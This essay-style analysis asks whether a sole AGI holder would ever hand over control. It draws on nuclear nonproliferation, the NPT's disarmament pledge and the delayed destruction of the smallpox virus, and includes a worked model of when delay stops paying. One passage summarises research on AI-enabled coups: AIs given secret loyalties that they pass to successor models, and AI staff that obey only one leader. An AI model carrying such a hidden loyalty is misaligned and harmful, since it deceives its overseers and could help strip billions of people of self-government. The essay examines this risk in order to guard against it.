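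Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted power reactors instead of agreements and found no clear link between reactors and weapons programmes. In any given year between 1954 and 2000, a country with a reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.20% for other countries. But countries with reactors tend to be richer and more industrial. After Miller adjusted for this, their odds were only about 40% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the countries that sought a bomb, four of the nine with energy programmes got one, as did three of the eight without.

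Weapons programmes are so rare that Miller's statistics could have missed a real effect, as he acknowledges. The two studies also measured different things, since more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Training and equipment might therefore make weapons more likely even if a working power industry doesn't. The kind of help matters too. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) looked only at sensitive transfers, such as bomb designs and the technology for making bomb material, and found that they were an important cause of proliferation.

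Miller accepts that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons programme easier to notice and punish. In declassified assessments, American intelligence underestimated a weapons programme's progress 15% of the time when the country had an energy programme and 52% of the time when it didn't. The United States also imposed sanctions more than three times as often on countries with energy programmes. Most reactors run on imported fuel, so a country that sought a bomb could also lose much of its electricity. Miller thinks this threat helps explain why Japan, Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons, though all four were friendly to the United States and so easier to persuade.

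Closer attention also led to more overestimates. The same assessments overestimated progress 48% of the time for countries with energy programmes, compared with 15% for the others. A project that watched its customers for signs of secret AI development might make many false accusations.

Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, adds that suppliers can attach conditions to nuclear assistance. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, most suppliers helped only countries that joined nonproliferation agreements, and her case studies show that this persuaded governments to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nuclear assistance could therefore make each recipient more capable of building a bomb while reducing the number of countries that tried to build one.

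For an AGI project, API access is the closest equivalent to imported reactor fuel, because the project can cut it off. Chips are more like the equipment for making bomb material, because whoever has them can use them for other purposes. The riskiest benefit of MacAskill's treaty is therefore that members would be allowed to buy the most advanced chips. Profits are safer, though a government could spend them on chips if it found a seller.

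API access is more dangerous than reactor fuel in one respect, because a customer could ask the AGI to help build another AGI. An AGI can do AI research, whereas a reactor can't explain how to build a bomb. The project would have to refuse such requests and stop customers from training their own models on the AGI's answers. It could avoid both problems by instead selling medicines and machine parts that the AGI had designed, although customers would then depend on the project to decide what was worth designing.

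Threatening to cut off a customer works only if the customer has no other supplier. Miller's 2017 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, warned that the United States was losing influence as buyers turned to Russia and other suppliers for reactors. An AGI project would face the same problem if a country that lost access could download an open-weight model nearly as good.

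## The nuclear powers' disarmament pledge and the charge of permanent monopoly

Most countries that wanted foreign reactors had to join nonproliferation agreements, and in the main one, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised never to build a bomb. The five nuclear-weapon states promised in the same treaty to negotiate on disarmament. More than 50 years later, they still have more than 11,000 nuclear weapons between them. This is probably the closest precedent for an AGI holder who agrees that its monopoly should end but decides for itself when.

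### What each side promised

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), or NPT, came into force in 1970 and has about 190 members. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Any other country can join only as a state without nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

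Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons give up the bomb in return for civilian nuclear technology, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass their weapons to anyone else. Under Article VI, every member also undertakes to negotiate about disarmament.

The treaty is much more exact about inspections than about disarmament. A founding member without nuclear weapons had 180 days to start negotiating its inspection agreement, which then had to take effect within 18 months. The treaty sets no schedule for disarmament and provides no inspectors to verify it. Members can't easily add a deadline, because any amendment needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states.

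### Article VI, phrase by phrase

Article VI is a single sentence. Its main phrases settle less than they seem to:

| Words | What they settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "Each of the Parties to the Treaty" | Every member has the duty, including those without nuclear weapons | Who must negotiate with whom, and who goes first |
| "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" | Members must genuinely try | Whether they must ever reach an agreement |
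| "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date" | Ending the race is urgent | How early is early enough |
| "and to nuclear disarmament" | Stopping the race isn't the only goal | Any date for disarming |
| "a treaty on general and complete disarmament" | Members must also seek limits on other weapons | Whether nuclear disarmament can wait for that treaty |
| "strict and effective international control" | Somebody must check | Who checks, and what happens to cheats |

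The guide *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2026), from Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, confirms that the treaty sets no timetable for disarmament. The treaty also designates no body to decide whether the nuclear-weapon states are keeping their pledge. Members review the treaty at a conference every five years, but they normally adopt conclusions only by consensus, so any nuclear-weapon state can block a finding against itself.

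Roscini's *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI* describes Article VI as perhaps the treaty's most ambiguous provision. The nuclear powers had resisted including disarmament at all. During the negotiations in the 1960s, India and Egypt wanted the treaty to require actual cuts, but the United States and the Soviet Union warned that tying disarmament to nonproliferation could wreck progress on both. Mexico proposed the wording about good faith, which the final text kept without the specific goals Mexico had attached. According to Chatham House's *Disarmament as Politics*, Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, called the provision an "imperfect obligation" when he introduced the wording in 1967.

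### Must the negotiators succeed?

The International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's main court, read Article VI as requiring more than an attempt to disarm. The UN General Assembly had asked it whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. The judges split seven to seven on the hardest part of that question but agreed unanimously that governments must pursue disarmament talks in good faith and bring them "to a conclusion". The court called this an obligation "to achieve a precise result", which was complete nuclear disarmament.

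Christopher Ford, then the US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, rejected this reading in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007). He pointed out that the court's opinion was only advisory and that nobody had asked it to interpret Article VI. One of the judges, Stephen Schwebel, also regarded the passage as a side remark without much authority, though he had voted for the conclusion.

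Ford's stronger arguments are about the text. The drafters knew how to write a firm duty, having written one for countries without nuclear weapons. If they had wanted to require a disarmament agreement, they could have written "conclude" as well as "pursue". The American negotiator Gerard Smith said at the time that Article VI "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement". The treaty's preamble also describes countries eliminating their nuclear weapons under a general disarmament treaty, after international tension has eased. Ford infers that no country has to give up all its nuclear weapons before then.

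He also argues that one country can't be guilty of failing to conclude a deal that needs the agreement of several, so if the United States makes Russia a fair offer and Russia refuses, the United States has done what Article VI requires.

The difference matters most if negotiations never succeed. Suppose the five nuclear-weapon states meet every year for a century, each makes an offer that seems reasonable to its own government, and they never agree. Ford's reading specifies what each country must do but doesn't ensure a result, so all five could have kept their promise every year. The court's reading requires a result, so they have failed together, but it is hard to say which of them broke the rule.

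Ford accepts that, on his view, a country that sincerely seeks talks during a runaway arms race complies with Article VI, while one that ends the race without seeking talks technically might not, although ending the race is plainly the better outcome. He also accepts that judging another government's good faith is "necessarily subjective", and he judged his own government's record to be excellent.

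I think most readers would find Ford's case stronger than the court's on the wording and drafting history. But that makes Article VI a worse model for designing a handover, because the nuclear powers agreed to it only in a form that did not oblige them to achieve disarmament.

### How the treaty became permanent

Article VI had no deadline, but the treaty's initial term was 25 years. Its members would then meet and decide by majority vote whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. That gave countries without nuclear weapons some leverage, because the nuclear powers would need their votes in 1995.

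Jean du Preez, who worked on the question as a South African diplomat, describes the options for extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2026). Many non-aligned countries favoured renewing the treaty for 25 years at a time. South Africa's diplomats considered a series of 15-year periods, with members voting before each new one. The nuclear powers would then have had to win over a majority every 15 years, probably by showing some progress on disarmament.

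The United States wanted indefinite extension, and President Clinton wrote to Nelson Mandela to ask for South Africa's support. Canada said it had collected signatures in support from 103 of the 175 members. But two campaign groups that studied the delegations' statements counted only 63 to 73 in favour, with about 92 undecided or preferring something else.

Deputy President Thabo Mbeki settled South Africa's position at a meeting in Pretoria two weeks before the conference. He thought the treaty was too important to risk on a limited extension, so South Africa would support extending it permanently and ask for a set of disarmament principles alongside the extension. Du Preez finds no evidence that American pressure changed Mbeki's mind.

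The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In exchange, countries without nuclear weapons got a package of commitments, which Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, set out in detail. A Canadian ambassador called the aim "permanence with accountability". The results so far are mixed:

| Commitment in 1995 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1996 | Governments finished on time, but the ban is still not in force |
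| Negotiate a treaty on material for nuclear weapons | No treaty |
| Make "systematic and progressive efforts" to cut arsenals | Large American and Russian cuts, which have since stalled |
| Seek a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | No such zone |

The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala, said a permanent treaty did not mean permanent "nuclear apartheid". But the members had just given up their power to end the treaty if it led to that.

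Du Preez accepts that countries without nuclear weapons lost leverage, though he isn't sure a renewable treaty would have turned out better. If members had chosen a 25-year term, they would have faced the next decision around the time of the 2022 conference, when they couldn't agree on much. If the vote had failed, countries without nuclear weapons would have lost the treaty that kept their neighbours from building bombs. Carrying out a threat to let the treaty expire would therefore have hurt them, perhaps as much as it hurt the nuclear powers.

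### More promises, and an attempt to enforce one

In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, as part of 13 practical steps towards disarmament. In 2010 the treaty's members agreed on 22 further actions. These promises were more specific than Article VI but no more enforceable. Ford regards the 13 steps as a statement of what governments thought was good policy in 2000. In Ford's view, carrying them out is evidence of good faith, but ignoring them isn't a breach of the treaty. One step called for bringing one American-Russian arms treaty into force and preserving another, but the first never took effect and the United States left the second in 2002.

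In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had exploded 67 nuclear devices between 1946 and 1958, went to the International Court of Justice and accused all nine nuclear-armed states of failing to negotiate disarmament. The court can hear a case only if both sides accept its authority, and only Britain, India and Pakistan had done so. It dismissed all three cases in 2016.

Britain was the only one of the three that had signed the NPT. The judges split eight to eight in its case, and the president's casting vote decided it. The majority found that no legal dispute had existed when the case began, because the Marshall Islands' earlier statements had not made Britain aware that the islands were accusing it of a breach. So the court never considered whether Britain had negotiated in good faith. A separate case against the United States failed in the American courts, which held that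 they could not enforce Article VI.

Other governments then tried to bypass the nuclear powers. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. A nuclear-armed country can join and then destroy its weapons under an agreed plan, and in 2022 the members set a limit of ten years for this. The ban now has a deadline, which Article VI lacks. However, no nuclear-armed country has joined, so the deadline applies to nobody, and the members can't make disarmament start. They can still prepare for it. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) reported on 30 November that governments were working on how to verify disarmament and help communities harmed by nuclear weapons.

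### Three failed conferences

The NPT's members have not agreed on a substantive conclusion at any of their last three review conferences. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed meeting about the Middle East zone, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying. In May 2026 the United States insisted on a passage criticising Iran's nuclear programme, which Iran refused to accept. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the final draft to a decision.

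Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames each failed conference on a single regional quarrel and thinks these conferences shouldn't focus on such quarrels. This account explains why the 2026 conference produced no document, but not why the document would have required so little of the nuclear powers.

The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the last draft at the 2026 NPT Review Conference omitted a principle included in earlier drafts, that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The drafters had also removed or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament and on the expansion of arsenals. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite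 their own disagreements, worked together to remove specific commitments. That left a call for dialogue that "could facilitate future arms control discussions".

The draft was never adopted, so deleting the line about possession changed no one's legal duties. It is also unclear which governments objected to that line. But the line was the clearest available statement that the treaty had not created a permanent monopoly, and the United States said it would have joined a consensus on the version without it.

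The drafts also became weaker on who should judge the nuclear powers' progress, apparently because those states did not want even to answer questions about it. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes a version that would have given each nuclear-weapon state a session at future review conferences, where other members could question it. UN officials would have collected the questions in advance. By the final day, according to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), the sessions would have been private, would have covered only the next five-year cycle and no longer had to include interactive discussion.

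New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, capped each country at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It expired in February 2026 with no successor, leaving the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in over 50 years, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

Russia offered to respect the old limits for another year. The United States wanted talks that included China, whose arsenal is growing. China replied that the United States, which it described as having the largest arsenal, was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others, though by most estimates Russia's arsenal is slightly larger. Each government could therefore say that it was willing to negotiate and that another was blocking progress, and Article VI provides no way to decide between them.

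### "Nuclear apartheid"

India made the charge of permanent monopoly most forcefully. It tested five nuclear devices in May 1998, and later that year Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in the article "Against Nuclear Apartheid". Singh argued that the five powers treated nuclear weapons as essential to their security and extended that protection to their allies, yet told India that it would be safer without them. He thought the permanent extension of the treaty had made this division permanent, and that India was entitled to nuclear weapons if the five wouldn't give up theirs.

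Singh's argument shows how resentment of a monopoly can lead to proliferation. Equal treatment could mean that nobody has the bomb or that more countries do, and India could bring about only the second. But India also had motives other than unfairness. It had fought a war with China in 1962, and Pakistan had its own weapons programme. India had also first exploded a nuclear device in 1974, two decades before the treaty became permanent.

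Indian Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had earlier proposed, in 1988, eliminating all nuclear weapons by 2010. Sagan nevertheless thinks that Indian and American leaders alike found it easy to accept lofty calls for disarmament because they expected little practical effect. Governments may have made so many disarmament promises partly because the promises required so little of them.

Countries that did join the treaty usually complain more narrowly that they kept their side of a bargain and the nuclear powers didn't. A United Nations record of a preparatory meeting shows the non-aligned members "deeply concerned" about the lack of progress. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative (2026), which includes American allies such as Japan and Germany, also calls progress inadequate, though it acknowledges decades of reductions.

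All five nuclear-weapon states are now modernising their arsenals. This may be legal because Article VI has no timetable, but many other NPT members see it as a breach of the treaty's spirit, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The NPT after New York* (2026). BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* (2026) describes a related problem. Governments increasingly treat the treaty's duties as separate, which lets a nuclear power demand strict compliance from Iran whatever it does about its own weapons. But linking the duties would let each side use the other's failures as an excuse, a problem Ford worried about in 2007.

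### The nuclear powers' reply

The nuclear powers can point to large cuts. Ford puts the American peak at 32,500 weapons in 1967. By January 2025 the United States had about 3,700 in its military stockpile and about 1,500 more waiting to be dismantled. The world total fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,200 in early 2025, a drop of more than 80%.

Yet the cuts did not end the monopoly. The same five countries are still the only ones the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and each still has enough weapons to destroy a large country's main cities. A holder can give up much surplus capability without giving up its special position. The cuts have also stagnated over the past decade, and some nuclear powers are adding weapons while becoming less open about them, according to *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026).

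Another part of the reply is that disarmament has to wait for a safer world. Nonproliferation eLearning's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* contrasts this view with that of most countries without nuclear weapons, which see disarmament as the basis for stability. Both views could be partly true. Russia won't disarm if its government fears NATO, and NATO members won't feel safe while Russia threatens them with nuclear weapons.

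The years after the Soviet Union collapsed were a rough test of the disarmament pledge. Relations between the great powers were unusually good, and the United States and Russia cut their arsenals quickly. But the five nuclear powers bound by the pledge never began joint negotiations on abolition. They could argue that a decade was too short, or that they already foresaw new dangers. Still, if the 1990s weren't safe enough even to start such talks, it is hard to know what conditions would be.

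Ukraine's experience also supports their caution. It gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s and received assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia later invaded. Ukraine had never had full control of the weapons, so they might not have protected it, but the outcome probably discouraged other governments from disarming.

Allies are another reason for delay. More than 30 countries rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, including several that could build their own. If the United States disarmed and South Korea responded by making a bomb, the world would have fewer warheads but perhaps no fewer nuclear powers. At the 2026 conference, several western European governments defended their arrangements for hosting American weapons, and Wan reports that some countries without nuclear weapons are relying on them more. The allies' demand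 for protection is real, but it also gives them and the nuclear powers a reason not to plan for the end of that protection.

The unequal treaty may have worked. NTI's *Risky Business* credits the NPT and related institutions with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states, and there are now nine. Alliances, cost and lack of interest must explain some of that. But only North Korea has ever announced that it was leaving the treaty, which suggests that most members still think an unfair treaty is better than none. The non-nuclear members' restraint is evidence that a limited monopoly can prevent proliferation for decades, but not that the treaty's five recognized nuclear powers had to keep their weapons for that long, since nobody knows whether the others would have shown the same restraint if the five had disarmed.

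### South Africa's six bombs

A government can give up nuclear weapons it has built, as South Africa did. Its apartheid government had made six and was working on a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ordered engineers to dismantle them, and South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk told the public about the bombs only in March 1993. International inspectors then checked the records and the remaining nuclear material to confirm that the programme had ended.

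South Africa's bombs had become less useful because Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk also wanted to end his country's isolation. Some critics suspect that he didn't want a Black-majority government to inherit nuclear weapons. He could have had all of these reasons.

South Africa gained from disarming under the treaty in a way that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states can't. It had no bomb before 1967, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, and membership helped it become a normal trading partner again. Britain and China are already members in good standing with their weapons, so disarming wouldn't improve their status under the treaty.

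South Africa also had no nuclear-armed rival next door, no allies under its protection, and only six bombs to account for. Its decision is therefore weak evidence about whether the United States could safely do the same, but it does refute the claim that states never give up nuclear weapons. The more useful lesson may be that South Africa disarmed because its government expected to be better off, when it had made no promise to disarm.

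### How an AGI project would differ

An AGI project's charter could copy Article VI almost word for word, committing the holder to pursue talks in good faith on transferring control. Thirty years later, the holder could point to annual meetings, some shared technology and a dangerous world, and nobody could prove it had broken its promise. Countries that had agreed in return not to build AGI would have been keeping their side from the first day. The United States proposed a similar sequence in the Baruch Plan, under which other countries would accept controls before it gave up its bombs.

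A single holder of AGI couldn't use the excuse available to each nuclear power, that it is waiting for the others to disarm, because it would have no equals. It could still argue that a weaker rival would catch up if it gave up sole control, but it would then have to explain why a wider governing body couldn't prevent that just as well.

Handing over an AGI project may also be safer than abolishing nuclear weapons. Schelling feared that disarmed countries would race to rearm in a crisis. If a holder transferred control of a working project to a larger group of governments, they could still use it to deter or detect a rival, so the handover need not start a similar race. The slow progress of nuclear disarmament is therefore only weak evidence that an AGI handover would be impractical.

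The comparison is less encouraging on incentives. Nuclear weapons cost their owners money and are no use for running a hospital or a factory. An AGI could do most of a country's work, so its holder would be giving up far more than South Africa did by dismantling its weapons, and more people at home would want to keep it.

Outsiders would also have less leverage over an AGI holder than non-nuclear states have over the nuclear powers. Any member can leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and several members could build a bomb within a few years, so the nuclear powers have to take some account of what those countries want. An AGI holder with a decisive advantage could prevent outsiders from building their own AGI whether or not they stayed in the agreement.

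Nuclear weapons have never given their owners general control over other countries. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan, although each had thousands of unused warheads. Most countries without nuclear weapons have governed themselves during the 56 years they have waited for the nuclear powers to disarm under Article VI. They might not be able to govern themselves for that long under an AGI holder that could disarm them without a fight.

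## Whether the argument becomes a permanent excuse

An AGI holder could make a sensible decision to postpone a handover every year and so never hand over. If hospitals will have better protection against cyberattacks next year, handing over will be safer then, but the same will probably be true a year later, and the year after that. The nuclear powers have had some reason for delay ever since they pledged to disarm, and some of those reasons were good.

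### How long it pays to wait

An example with invented numbers shows when waiting stops being worthwhile. Suppose that handing over an AGI project today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, because the new controllers might race each other or let terrorists get the technology. The holder runs this risk only once, at the handover, and it falls as defences improve, to 12% after one year, 8% after two, 6% after three and 5% after four. But each year of monopoly carries a 3% risk that someone uses the AGI to seize power irreversibly, which we assume would be equally bad. The holder should then wait two years but not three, because the third year lowers the handover risk by only 2 percentage points while adding a 3% risk that someone seizes power.

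If the holder hands over now, the chance of disaster is 20%. If it waits a year, it has a 97% chance of getting through the year without a seizure of power, and then an 88% chance of a safe handover. The chance that both go well is about 85.4%, which leaves about a 14.6% chance of disaster, so waiting is clearly better.

| Years of waiting | Risk of the handover itself | Risk of a seizure of power first | Chance of either disaster |
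|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 12% | 3.0% | 14.6% |
| 2 | 8% | 5.9% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 6% | 8.7% | 14.2% |
| 4 | 5% | 11.5% | 15.9% |

The best time to hand over is after two years, when the handover risk is 8%. A third year would cut that risk by two percentage points but add almost three points of risk from a seizure of power. So the holder should hand over at two years, even though 8% is still frightening and it knows that waiting two more years would lower the handover risk to 5%.

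Whether a holder should wait depends on how fast the handover risk is falling, so showing that a handover is still dangerous isn't enough to justify delay. Waiting makes sense if the risk is 10% and will halve by next year, but not if it is 30% and isn't falling.

The best date also depends on how bad each disaster would be. If a dictatorship would be half as bad as a failed handover, the holder should wait until the risk falls to 6%. If it would be twice as bad, the holder should act at 12%. The threshold is also 12% if the two are equally bad but the yearly risk of a seizure is 5% instead of 3%.

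Now suppose the holder counts the yearly risk as zero. It then considers only the risk of the handover, which falls every year, so it keeps waiting as long as it expects any improvement. If the risk fell by a tenth of a percentage point each year after the fourth, this holder would wait ten more years to get from 5% to 4%, and then keep waiting for 3.9%. During those ten years there would be a 26% chance of a seizure of power.

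Underestimating the risk does much less damage than ignoring it. A holder who estimated the risk at 0.5% a year would hand over at 5%, two years late, raising the chance of disaster from 13.4% to 15.9%.

Even a holder who counts the risk of waiting correctly can wait forever if its forecasts are too hopeful. Suppose the handover risk is stuck at 12%, but each year the holder's advisers expect it to fall to 8% within a year. Waiting looks right every time, because the expected four-point drop outweighs the three-point risk of dictatorship from waiting another year. After ten years, the world has run a 26% risk of dictatorship, and the handover risk is still 12%.

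### Why a holder might count the risk as zero

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how someone could use advanced AI to seize power. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed help from many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can ignore orders or warn the press. AI that does these people's jobs could remove that protection.

A head of state or the head of an AI project could replace human staff with AIs that obey only their leader. Someone could also give an AI a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to follow the law until it had a chance to help its real master. If that AI helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Or a small group with sole access to the most capable AI could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

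A holder can easily overlook these dangers. A president whose AI army never disobeys will probably consider it reliable. A secret loyalty leaves little evidence unless somebody looks for it, so a holder who hasn't looked can truthfully report finding none. Sole access is the monopoly itself, so the holder prolongs that danger by waiting to dissolve the project.

The holder also has less to lose than everyone else. If the head of the project seizes power, eight billion people lose their say in how they live, but the head gains a great deal. A leader who would enjoy ruling might even count the 3% risk as a benefit, and keep waiting while a handover was becoming more dangerous. A board whose members feared each other would take the risk more seriously, since any of them could be on the losing side. This is one advantage of sharing control before the project succeeds.

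The holder also supplies most of the evidence. Its engineers can demonstrate the dangers of a handover by asking the AGI to find a new way to attack a power grid and showing the result to parliament. Nobody can demonstrate the risk of a coup in the same way. Outsiders who suspect that the AGI has a hidden loyalty can't test for one without the holder's permission.

Even a decade of good behaviour by the holder is only weak evidence that the risk of a seizure is low. If the risk were 3% a year, there would still be a 74% chance of ten years passing without one.

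None of this requires the holder to lie. People who know they have no plans for a coup may sincerely put the chance of one at zero, and forget that a project lasting 20 years could have four or five leaders. They are also judging whether their own project should continue, and their salaries, status and sense of purpose depend on the answer.

Outsiders have biases as well. A rival government that wants the AGI has a strong incentive to play down the danger of handing it over, and a company hoping to become one of the successors would profit from an early break-up. Taking the decision away from the holder would do little good if it went to someone with just as much to gain from the result.

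### An old dispute about temporary rule

In the 1870s, socialists argued about whether people who take power for a limited purpose will ever give it up. Karl Marx and his followers wanted workers to take over the state and use it to abolish classes, after which nobody would need a state in the old sense. The Russian anarchist Bakunin, in *Statism and Anarchy* (1873), predicted that workers who became rulers would stop being workers and represent only themselves. He especially scorned rule by scientific experts, who he thought would exaggerate their own knowledge and become tyrants. The Marxists expected the dictatorship to be temporary, but Bakunin answered that every dictatorship has "no objective other than self-perpetuation".

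Marx copied long passages of the book into a notebook and argued with them. In these notes, published in 1926 as *Conspectus of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy*, he replied that the workers' rule could last only as long as the economic basis of classes survived. Until that basis disappeared, the workers would have to use force against their remaining enemies. Afterwards, the means they had used would "fall aside". He also denied that workers would stop being workers by holding office, any more than a factory owner stops being a capitalist by joining the town council.

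Marx's reply has the same form as an AGI holder's argument for waiting: the danger justifies the power, so the power should end when the danger does. This at least gives a condition for ending the rule, but it doesn't specify who decides that the condition has been met, and it assumes that the rulers have no interest of their own in staying in power.

The Soviet Communist Party eventually declared that the condition had been met, stating in its 1961 programme that the dictatorship of the proletariat had completed its historic task in the Soviet Union. The party now called the country a "state of the whole people" and went on ruling it for another 30 years. Marx might have objected that the Soviet economy was not what he had in mind, but by then only the party could decide whether the condition had been met.

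Bakunin was still wrong to say this of every dictatorship. The Portuguese officers who overthrew their government in April 1974 held free elections exactly a year later, and an elected government took office the year after that. They had promised to do so, and would have faced resistance from voters, political parties and many of their own soldiers if they had refused. An AGI holder whose AIs did the soldiers' work would have less to fear from breaking a similar promise.

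### The smallpox virus

Governments have been postponing the destruction of the smallpox virus since the 1990s. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). In 1980 the World Health Organization (WHO) confirmed that vaccination had wiped out the disease. By the mid-1980s all known stocks of the virus were in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and in 1986 a WHO committee recommended destroying them.

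| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1990 | WHO's advisers recommend destruction by the end of 1993 |
| 1994 | The advisers propose June 1995 instead, and WHO's board then postpones the question |
| 1996 | The World Health Assembly recommends destruction on 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | The Assembly allows "temporary" retention until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | The Assembly allows further temporary retention, with no new date |
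| 2011 | The Assembly reaffirms that the virus should be destroyed, again with no date |
| 2024 | The Assembly endorses continued retention |
| 2029 | Next planned review, unless the Assembly holds one sooner |

In 1996 the Assembly, in which WHO's member countries vote, resolved to destroy the smallpox virus, but the resolution required another decision before anyone did so. Governments were supposed to use the three years in between to build a broader consensus. The 1996 decision still looked final at the time, and Cooper (1996), in *World to be rid of smallpox 'by 2000'*, reported that WHO had "finally agreed" to wipe out the virus.

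WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) reports that 79 of WHO's 191 members replied to a survey on destroying the smallpox virus. Of those, 74 supported destruction, four were undecided and one was opposed. WHO's expert committee was less united. Five of its nine members wanted to destroy the virus by June 1999, two wanted to destroy it eventually, after a review in five years, and two wanted to keep it because it might yield useful scientific information.

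The Assembly chose a short delay for research. Its new advisers thought that limited work could be justified, but that it should "under no circumstances" continue past the end of 2002, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000). In May 2002 the research was behind schedule, so the Assembly authorised "further, temporary, retention". Its resolution, *Smallpox eradication* (2002), replaced the deadline with a promise to set a new one once the results allowed governments to agree on a date.

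The People's Health Movement complained in its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that the number of research projects was increasing even though a major review in 2011 had found the programme nearly finished. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of keeping the virus, the two countries that held it, Russia and the United States, were the ones that most strongly opposed destroying it in 2014. Independent reviewers had concluded that the research no longer had a compelling public health purpose. Russia replied that its laboratory was still developing drugs, and the United States pointed to new threats from synthetic biology.

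### What keeping the virus achieved

The delay did lead to medical advances. In 2018 the United States approved tecovirimat, the first drug for treating smallpox. Scientists also improved the tests that doctors would need in an outbreak, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). If smallpox came back, most people alive today would have no immunity, since routine vaccination stopped decades ago.

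Smallpox research has also helped against mpox, a related but much less deadly disease. Countries reported 190,683 confirmed mpox cases and 529 deaths between January 2022 and July 2026, according to WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026). WHO reported in 2025 that member countries at the 2024 Assembly had noted that research with the smallpox virus had been useful in mpox emergencies.

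It is less clear how many of these benefits required the live virus. The main mpox vaccine was originally a smallpox vaccine, but WHO's advisers concluded in 1999 that work on new vaccines shouldn't depend on access to the live virus. By 2018 most of them thought that vaccine development no longer needed it beyond the studies already approved. A trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo also found in 2024 that the drug, tecovirimat, didn't make mpox patients' sores heal faster.

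The possibility of synthesizing smallpox affects both sides of the argument. In January 2018, scientists published work in which they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA. If someone could build smallpox the same way, destroying the stocks would give less protection, and the world would need good treatments whatever happened to the stocks in Atlanta and Siberia. But governments could also recreate the virus for research, so they would lose less by destroying it. Forgotten samples are another reason for caution. In 2014, staff at another American facility found old vials, six of which contained live smallpox virus.

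The goal of the research changed once scientists reached it. In 2018 most of the advisers wanted to keep the live virus for drug development, and stressed the need for a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat. The United States approved one, brincidofovir, in 2021, but the virus remained in storage. In 2024 the advisers noted that the mpox virus had become resistant to tecovirimat in a few patients after long treatment, and recommended developing more drugs. Brincidofovir can also damage the liver, so doctors would like something safer. Each request was reasonable, but there will always be a better drug to look for.

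The two laboratories that kept the variola virus also helped judge the research on it. In 1999 the advisers recommended a five-member panel to oversee that research, with one seat for each laboratory. The full committee is broader, and WHO draws its members from every region. By 2024 it was advising by consensus that the laboratories should keep the virus, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

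Outside inspectors have visited the two laboratories 15 times since 2009, according to WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports*. The United States left WHO in January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026), and a letter published by Senator Kaine's office warned that this made the virus less secure. Inspectors still visited Atlanta that spring, and WHO (2026) reported no problem that needed immediate correction. But the inspectors judge only whether the laboratories store the virus safely, not whether they should still have it.

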